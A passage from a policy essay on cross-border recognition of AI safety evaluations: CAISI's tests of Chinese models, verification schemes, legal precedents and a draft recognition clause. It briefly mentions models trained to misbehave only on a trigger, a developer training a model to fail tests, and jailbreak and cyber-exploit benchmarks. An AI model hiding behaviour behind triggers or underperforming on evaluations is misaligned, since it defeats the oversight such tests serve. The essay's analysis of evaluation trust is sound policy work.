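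CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results, then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

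DeepSeek's own report had put V4 level with American models only two months old. Both comparisons may be accurate for their tests. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. But it gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's two-month-old Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, so a user who cared mostly about mathematics would see hardly any lag.

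The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July evaluation of a model from another Beijing company.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
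| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 probably scored low on PortBench because the strongest models still differ on long practical tasks, even though they all do well on the science questions. PortBench is also secret, so Chinese developers could not have trained on it, but this is a less likely explanation because ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap. A government that compared only the science scores would badly underestimate the difference.

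CAISI and Britain's AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws.

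These evaluations go out of date quickly. In August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 and said the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). CAISI's July result is for GLM-5.2, so it cannot be used to check that claim.

### Are the American tests biased?

China has good reason to be suspicious of CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A host should worry most about this kind of conflict of interest, where the minister responsible for an evaluator uses its findings to promote domestic products.

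The methods leave some room for bias too. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public. It ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service might add. This is a fair comparison for someone who downloads the model, but perhaps not for someone who uses it through Z.ai, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI and AISI compared the model's 32.2% on ExploitBench with an average of 76.2% for American models that they did not identify (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so outsiders cannot check that average.

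Still, the published results do not look like propaganda. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. It reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up properly. It also found that a prompt Z.ai recommends raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, and it used that prompt, which an evaluator who wanted the model to look weak could have left out.

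CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July. Two weeks later, its joint assessment with Britain reported 24% without explaining the change. The difference is tiny compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it shows why a host should want the logs even when it trusts the tester.

Some American politicians doubt that tests can show whether a Chinese model is safe. In a report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is technically plausible, because a developer can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. But the argument also applies to American models, and if both governments rejected every favourable test for this reason, no evaluation could reassure either of them.

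### Who tests models in China

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, represents several institutions internationally, but those institutions do the testing.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its tests depend on cooperation from Chinese companies, which register their models and later receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But most of its reported results are anonymous, so a foreign government often cannot tell which model a warning concerns.

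The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has the support of the city government and close ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its director, Zeng Yi, also co-led the World Internet Conference's November report. Shanghai AI Laboratory is another state-backed research body. Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise, ran the biological and chemical tests for the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia and Z.ai staff also wrote a guide to managing the risks of open models together, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and a host considering a Concordia test of a Z.ai model would want to know about that collaboration.

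The Beijing institute has published the most useful comparison with American models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy and hate speech to biology and self-replication. It also tested them with five kinds of jailbreak. It ranked Anthropic's Claude models safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families close behind. Jailbreaks sharply raised the success rate of attacks on Meta's Llama models but sometimes lowered it for Claude.

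The Chinese institute ranked an American company first, so it was evidently not just promoting Chinese products. But it rated DeepSeek far more favorably than CAISI did in September 2025. CAISI tested R1 and V3.1, while the Beijing researchers tested later versions, such as V3.2, with different questions and attacks. DeepSeek's models may have improved, or they may resist the Beijing attacks better than the American ones. The two institutes could find out by running each other's attacks on the same DeepSeek model files, and Tong and colleagues have published their benchmark.

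Shared testing would not resolve some disagreements. China's internet regulator requires companies to assess their chatbots before offering them to the public, and checks that the answers stay within political limits. CAISI counted the "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives that DeepSeek repeated, and treated them as a fault. The same answer could therefore help a model pass in one country and count against it in the other. Any recognition between the two would have to leave out political content and cover only dangers that both governments want to prevent.

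### What open weights allow, and what closed models prevent

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly because Z.ai had published its weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not block the test, see the questions or quietly change the model. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the same files years later. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*.

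The developer of a closed model can refuse an evaluator an account, or change the model or its filters between runs. CAISI could ask American companies to switch off their filters for its capability tests, but Chinese researchers presumably had to test the version that customers use. They could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1.

China can therefore rerun the Chinese half of CAISI's comparison but not the American half. If a Chinese official suspects that CAISI exaggerated the eight-month lag by giving GPT-5.5 more help than DeepSeek V4, nobody in Beijing can check by repeating CAISI's run of GPT-5.5.

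The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much an evaluation can depend on the timing of publication. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their results on 23 July and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to selected cyber tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark, so the estimate was more uncertain than those for other models.

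Open weights also have drawbacks. Users can strip out a model's safeguards, so CAISI treated its misuse figures as a lower bound. An evaluation of published weights also doesn't cover stronger models that the developer keeps private. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the United States would face the same barrier to evaluation that China faces now.

### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

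The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. A new round followed in 2026, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces to the May summit in Beijing. In September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November, and that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

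On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would help each side understand the other's methods, but would not bring them closer to accepting each other's results. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

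Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". But the United States had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting, and Trump used the trip to oppose global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

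The November summit took place, but it is not clear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue. As late as 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion of how the two countries were proceeding with the Dialogue (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026).

The incident channel could be useful even between governments that do not trust each other's tests. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Reporting such an incident embarrasses a government's own industry, so the warning is easier to believe than an assurance that a model is safe. The receiving government can also act on it with little effort, for example by searching its networks for the same attack. Unreported incidents are a harder problem, because neither side can use the channel to find out what the other has left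 out.

Third countries may have less freedom to use both sides' evidence. Semafor cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI and to demand that they stay out of Beijing's framework. Under such plans, a country that depends on foreign evaluations could lose access to Chinese ones even when they are sound.

### Checking a claim without trusting the other side

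On 24 November Chinese, American and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the United States and China could verify each other's AI commitments. They discuss ways to turn general goals into specific, checkable claims, and describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They also caution that the mechanisms are at different stages of development and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

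The PCAOB's work in Hong Kong is a good example of *oversight*, in which inspectors read records, question staff and follow up anything odd. Suppose Heron is a closed model and the home and host governments are adversaries. Host inspectors could watch the home institute run the 300 virology questions and ask why it chose its prompts. They might also learn things the developer wants to keep secret, so the home government would probably insist on having its own officials present.

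*Proofs* can reveal less. An essay in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. Heron's developer could prove that a model with a particular digital fingerprint scored 62% on an agreed set of questions. The host would learn the score without seeing the weights. The proof would not show whether the questions were good or whether the developer had trained Heron to fail them, so the host would need to choose the questions itself and keep them hidden until the test.

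*Infrastructure* means the chips and data centres that run the models. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a scheme with verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. There, the home government could load Heron's weights and the host could load its questions. Both could inspect the testing program, and only the score would leave the centre. Verification hardware in other data centres might then show that the model in daily use is the one that was tested. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay from Amodo, which is building verification tools, lists nearly the same claim among those that states might want to verify: that the model running on certain computers "has passed certain evals".

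A sealed test of this kind conflicts with good elicitation, because evaluators need to read a model's answers to improve their prompts. If the host's virologists see only the final score, they may underestimate Heron's capabilities. The two sides could let a few specialists read the answers inside the centre and take out only their notes, but the test would then rely on the human inspectors that the technology was meant to replace.

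Both governments would also have to trust the monitoring device. Neither would accept one that the other had designed and built alone, since it might hide a way to copy the weights or falsify the score. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could research verification in a way that both would trust. American and Chinese engineers could start with a model whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.2, and try to cheat the device before anyone relies on it for a model with secret weights.

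## What the cases share, and a recognition clause built from them

Courts, regulators and governments have settled the choice between relying on others and checking for themselves in very different ways.

| Case | Relation of the parties | What the host compared | Strength of the presumption | Who could challenge it | What ended it | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solange* line | National court and the EU | Protection of rights in general | None in 1974, very strong since 1986 | Affected people and companies, German courts | Nothing so far; the 2020 ruling used a separate power | In 2020, documents explaining the ECB's decision |
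| *Bosphorus* line | European rights court and the EU | Rights and the means of enforcing them | Strong, but one manifest failure rebuts it | The person affected | A question no court had referred; a prison cell that was too small | Full review or damages in that case |
| *Kadi* | EU court and the UN Security Council | The chance to contest a listing | None | The listed person | There was none to end | A UN Ombudsperson, but only in part |
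| Arrest warrants | Equal EU member states | Prisons and courts | Very strong | The person sought | A real risk to that person | Specific information about their treatment |
| Data transfers | The EU and a non-member | Surveillance law and redress | None until the Commission finds equivalence | Any user, through a regulator or court | Judgments in 2015 and 2020 | New American limits and a review court |
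| Boeing 737 MAX | Partner regulators | A design against European rules | Strong outside the areas EASA sampled | EASA itself | Two crashes | Design changes and EASA's own tests |
| Common Criteria | About thirty governments | A product against its stated claims | Strong up to a set level | Other members, through peer assessment | Members narrowed it in 2014 | Shared test specifications |
| Audit inspections | Strategic adversaries | Nothing, as the dispute was over access | None | The American audit board | There was none to end | Access under the 2022 protocol |
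| Safety institutes | Mostly allies | Scores on the same test | None agreed | The institutes themselves | No recognition to end, but Britain lost early access in September 2026 | Access returned in October after lobbying |

In every case with a presumption, the deferring side kept some power to investigate for itself. But the evidence that prompted it to investigate often came from outside the official relationship. A former contractor exposed the NSA's surveillance, Council of Europe inspectors reported on the prisons, and two crashes exposed MCAS. A host that hears only from the home institute will probably learn of a serious failure late.

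In most of the repairs, the home side disclosed information or changed its own rules, and neither side had to admit that the other was in charge.

Other features of the cases are harder to apply to AI safety evaluations. The arrest warrant system depends on a shared court, which could tell Irish and Dutch judges how to treat Polish ones. *Bosphorus* depends on a shared list of rights against which the EU's protection could be compared. Safety institutes have no common court and no shared risk thresholds. *Kadi*, the data transfers and the audit inspections depended on one side having something to lose by leaving the arrangement. The Security Council needed European banks, American companies wanted European data, and Chinese companies wanted American investors.

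Aviation and the Common Criteria rely least on these conditions. They need a technical standard and a commercial interest in avoiding repeated tests, so they are the best starting point for AI. The courts are a better guide to handling doubts.

### Scholars who extend the formula

Like safety institutes, international tribunals have no higher body to tell them which should give way. Lavranos (2008) proposed the German formula as a remedy in *The Solange-Method as a Tool for Regulating Competing Jurisdictions*. In *On the Need to Regulate Competing Jurisdictions between International Courts and Tribunals* (2009), he argued that without a hierarchy, only soft methods are available. These include *comity*, the respect that courts voluntarily show one another, and he thought the Solange method was its most useful form.

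A dispute over tyres shows how two legal systems can place conflicting demands on the same party. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, but exempted its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, after a regional tribunal ruled against it. *Competing Jurisdictions between MERCOSUR and WTO* (Lavranos and Vielliard, 2008) points out that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body did not defer to the tribunal's ruling. It counted the exemption against Brazil. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if one government required it to publish test details that another treated as secret.

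Lawyers call the version for equal states *horizontal Solange*. Member states cooperate as long as each systematically respects core European rights, and national courts check whether other member states do so. Under this theory, proof of a systemic violation is enough to suspend cooperation. The Court of Justice has not accepted that such proof is enough in arrest warrant cases, but the theory may suit safety institutes better than criminal courts, because no suspect escapes trial when a host stops relying on a foreign institute.

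*Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos 2013) examines the formula as an argument courts use to pressure a body they cannot judge. European judges had no jurisdiction over the Security Council, so they reviewed their own governments' measures and pointed to the poor remedies at the UN. They did this in *Kadi*; in *Ahmed*, where the UK Supreme Court struck down British asset freezes in January 2010; and in *Nada*, a 2012 Strasbourg judgment against Switzerland. In each case they hinted that they might defer to a better UN procedure.

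Tzanakopoulos finds three conditions for that deference, which the EU's General Court set out most clearly. An independent body must be able to decide cases on the law and the facts, removing a name must not require consensus in the Sanctions Committee, and the government that proposed the name must have a duty to disclose its evidence. He thought the Ombudsperson fell short mainly on disclosure. Later, in *Al-Dulimi*, the Strasbourg court explicitly found for the first time that the UN sanctions system protected rights insufficiently, according to Platon's *The equivalent protection test from European Union to United Nations*. But the court's Grand Chamber decided the case in 2016 without ruling on equivalence.

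In *When Solange I Met Neubauer*, Benvenisti (2025) would let national courts apply the 1974 approach to every international organisation whose measures affect constitutional rights. He expects this to make the organisations work better more often than it harms them. He adds that the reviewing court must also consider people abroad whom its decision will affect, a condition he takes from a 2021 German climate case brought partly by people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

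*Solange I in the Mirror of Time* (Lang, 2025) best explains why the formula might change behaviour. Lang calls it a "graduated accountability mechanism" because the German court threatened to keep reviewing European law but offered to stop if protection improved. The court's later powers, over ultra vires acts and constitutional identity, offer less of a reward because they give the European judges no prospect of lighter review. An AI agreement that only punished failure would have the same weakness.

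### Does it hide a claim to supremacy?

A host that uses the formula promises to defer, but it also decides what counts as equivalent, usually by its own law. Lang, Kovács and Kumm (2025), in *Re-Examining Solange I*, acknowledge that in the 1974 order the court viewed conflicts over rights "through a purely nationalised prism". They also describe a hostile reading, in which the order began a line of resistance to Europe based on the supremacy of the national constitution.

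Critics say much the same of the Court of Justice. Kochenov and van Wolferen write that it pretends to value dialogue between judges while relying on its own supremacy. *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi* (2010) calls the *Kadi* judgment a sharp departure from the traditional embrace of international law. Tzanakopoulos argues that the European courts were in practice "forcing disobedience" on their own states.

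The critics are right that the formula leaves the final decision with whoever applies it. But Lang has a good defense of the German court. The court offered to hand over its review to anyone who protected rights well enough, which judges who cared only about their own power would be unlikely to do. In *Ahmed*, Lord Mance similarly thought that a judicial remedy at either the national or the international level would be enough.

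The objection is weaker still for safety institutes. EU law claims primacy in Germany, so a German refusal reduces the EU's authority. A home institute claims no authority over the host's market, so it loses none when the host decides for itself. The main danger is unequal size, because the United States or the EU can make its own idea of equivalence a condition of access to a large market, while Kenya cannot. Two governments can reduce this danger by writing down the criteria in advance and applying them in both directions.

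### Does it need an independent judge?

Captured courts have already abused the formula. Hungary's Constitutional Court in 2016 and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in 2021 borrowed from German case law to excuse their governments from EU obligations. According to Lang and colleagues, Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech conclude that national courts should go back to accepting the primacy of EU law. Lang and colleagues are less sure, and ask why abuse by captured courts should oblige properly functioning ones to change.

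Returning to primacy is not an option for AI, because no law or court stands above the safety institutes. The problem of independence is also worse, since officials rather than judges would apply the formula. A minister who promotes domestic AI companies could suspend a foreign institute to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. A clause can give the decision to someone else, require reasons and keep each suspension narrow, though it can't make the minister as independent as a judge.

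### A draft clause

The clause below would suit two governments that broadly trust each other's testers. It covers test scores, while the host decides whether the AI system is safe and whether to permit its release. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

1. *Scope.* The host accepts the home institute's scores for the risks and tests listed in the annex. This applies only to the exact model version and safeguards that the institute tested. It ends after twelve months, or sooner if the developer trains the model further, weakens its filters or gives it new tools.
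2. *Access and disclosure.* The home institute gives the host its code, settings, logs and result on every question, and states what access it had. Three cleared specialists from the host may read secret questions. The home government may delay the host's own access to a model by no more than ten days. It reports any change to the institute's mandate or outside oversight within the same period.
3. *Sample.* The host may re-test 10% of the questions in any test without giving a reason. It chooses the questions and may use its own prompts. After two years without a serious discrepancy, the limit falls to 5%.
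4. *Doubt.* The host may question a score if its own result differs by more than the margin in the annex. It may also do so if anyone supplies specific, reliable and recent evidence of a serious flaw. One such flaw is enough.
5. *Request for information.* The home institute answers written questions within ten working days. If it does not, the host may disregard the score.
6. *Suspension.* Where the evidence suggests a risk of grave harm, the host may suspend acceptance before asking questions. A body with no responsibility for trade decides and publishes its reasons. The suspension covers only the affected tests and models, unless the flaw runs through the institute's work.
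7. *Restoration.* The notice of suspension states what evidence would end it. The host decides within 30 days of receiving that evidence and may repeat the test first.
8. *Security exception.* Either government may withhold classified material, delay access for a further ten days, or refuse to rely on a score for its classified systems. A named minister approves each use and each renewal in writing. The host need not accept a score if it cannot see the supporting material.

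The narrow scope addresses Judge Ress's complaint in *Bosphorus* that a general finding of equivalence covers too much. Lang argues that judges who review a treaty before ratification cannot foresee how an organisation will use its powers, and that a refusal at that stage might end the whole project, whereas a later refusal to apply one measure has limited effects. The host likewise needs to be able to reject one virology score without ending the agreement. The link to an exact version comes from the Common Criteria, and the annual limit comes from the 737 MAX, where small changes had accumulated for decades.

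Singapore's first maths score in the 2024 pilot justifies requiring logs and code, since nobody could have found the error from the total alone. A more general reason is that evaluation methods are not standardised, which makes the resulting safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). The clause limits delay to ten days because of the White House's request of September 2026, and it requires changes in oversight to be reported because of the dismissals at the American privacy board.

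The clause lets the host pick its own sample because nobody pointed out MCAS to EASA. Even a small sample is likely to catch some kinds of error. Suppose the home institute's software wrongly marked 19 of Heron's 300 questions, about the same proportion as in Singapore's first run. A random sample of 30 would include at least one about 87% of the time, and the host could then see in the logs what had gone wrong. A sample is much less likely to reveal poor elicitation if the host reuses the home institute's prompts, so the clause lets the host write its own. The lower limit after two good years is the reward that Lang finds in the original formula.

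The clause takes its threshold from *Bivolaru and Moldovan*, where one well-documented failure was enough, and rejects the German requirement of a general decline. Anyone may supply the evidence, because the complaint that ended Safe Harbour came from a law student. The rule on unanswered questions follows *Aranyosi*, because treating silence as consent would give an institute with something to hide a reason not to answer.

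EASA's grounding of the 737 MAX justifies suspending recognition before anyone has proved the cause of a problem. The lapse of Swiss stock exchange recognition looked like retaliation, so the clause keeps trade officials out of the decision. The Polish cases justify the wider suspension when a flaw affects an institute's work as a whole, since political pressure may not show up in the logs of a single test.

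The restoration rule is based on the German bond-buying dispute, which ended quickly because the court had asked for something the ECB could supply. EASA's review of the 737 MAX is the source of the right to repeat the test first. The security exception draws on the Common Criteria, whose own exception covers only sensitive uses of a product, and on the rule from *Kadi* that an authority may keep its evidence secret but cannot then expect others to rely on it.

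### When is a second test worth the cost?

The clause lets a host re-test a sample whenever it likes, but it still has to decide when to repeat a whole evaluation. Let *r* be the chance that Heron has a dangerous flaw, *m* the chance that the home institute missed it, and *d* the chance that the host would catch a flaw the home institute had missed. *L* is the loss that the host would avoid by catching it, and *C* is the cost of the second test, including delay and any added risk of a leak. The host should re-test if

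r × m × d × L > C

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose *r* is 5%, *d* is 50% and the loss is 100 times the cost of the test. If the home institute misses 20% of dangerous flaws, the expected gain is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 100C = 0.5C

This gain is half what the test costs, so the host should accept the home result. If the home institute misses 50%, the gain rises to 1.25C and the host should re-test. The two options break even at a miss rate of 40%.

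A sample can be worthwhile even when a full test is not. Suppose re-testing 30 questions gives the host a 20% chance of catching a missed flaw. At the lower miss rate, the gain is 0.2C, so the sample is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth as much as the full test. It may cost more than that, because setting up access can cost nearly as much for 30 questions as for 300.

The result is very sensitive to *L*. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost, the break-even miss rate would fall to 4%, and few institutes could credibly claim a lower one. For the gravest biological risks, then, a second test will nearly always be worth its cost if the host can run it well.

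How well it can do so depends on *d*. If reusing the home institute's questions and prompts reduces *d* to 5%, the gain is only about 0.13C even when the home institute misses half of all dangerous flaws. The host would do better to pay for new questions or stronger elicitation.

The calculation also shows why hosts may test too little. Suppose ten countries would each lose 10C if Heron's flaw went undetected, and the home institute misses half of such flaws. One country acting alone would gain only 0.125C from a test that costs C, so none would run it. Together, the ten would gain 1.25C from the same test. This is a practical reason for hosts to consider people abroad, as Benvenisti asks courts to do, and to share the cost of one good second test.

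### An ally with better access

Suppose the clause had bound the United States and Britain in September 2026, and a developer had given the American government a new model 30 days before release. Washington could have delayed British access for ten days, then another ten under the security exception. That would have left AISI ten days before release, unless a minister signed a renewal. Britain would also have received the American scores and logs.

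The clause would only have worked if the governments, not just their institutes, had signed it. Even then, Britain's remedy would have been weak, because suspending recognition of American scores would have hurt Britain more than the United States. But a minister would have had to put each delay in writing, whereas the actual request became public only through a leak. To get more, Britain would need to offer something the United States wanted, such as its testers' findings.

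### An institute whose mandate changes

AISI is a real example. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the institute's mandate in 15 months, as it moved from broad AI safety towards national security and took its present name. The paper argues that the new name put civil society's concerns outside the institute's scope and gave the affected public less chance to contest its work.

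Under the clause, Britain would report such a change and its partners would review the annex one risk at a time. They would have no reason to drop AISI's cyber scores, since a security mandate might well improve them. If AISI no longer studied a risk, any partner that had relied on it for that risk would remove the entry and run its own tests. Civil society groups could still send evidence of a flaw to the host, even if the home institute had stopped listening to them.

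Joint tests would normally help a host judge whether an institute's work had changed, but the last one that Adan and colleagues found dates from July 2025. As this evidence ages, a host should raise its estimate of *m*. With the invented numbers above, raising it from 20% to 50% would justify a full second test. The clause works better here than in the dispute between allies because the host can respond without the home government's help.

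### A rival's closed model

Suppose instead that China is the host and Heron is a closed American model. Neither government would give the other its logs or let foreign specialists read secret biology questions, so the clause fails at its second paragraph. Even if China thought the chance of a missed or concealed flaw was close to 100%, its chance of catching the flaw without access to Heron would be close to zero, so the expected gain from trying would be too.

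The two governments could adopt some parts of the clause without the rest. They could agree to answer questions about serious incidents within a fixed time. They could also try one sealed test on one listed risk, using the host's own secret questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of AI scientists from several regions, lists risk evaluations and some verification mechanisms among the areas where competing countries might both gain from cooperating.

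The host would have no reason to presume that the next result was sound, even if the first test went well. If the rival refused a sealed test, the host could still keep Heron off government networks and other systems it controls.
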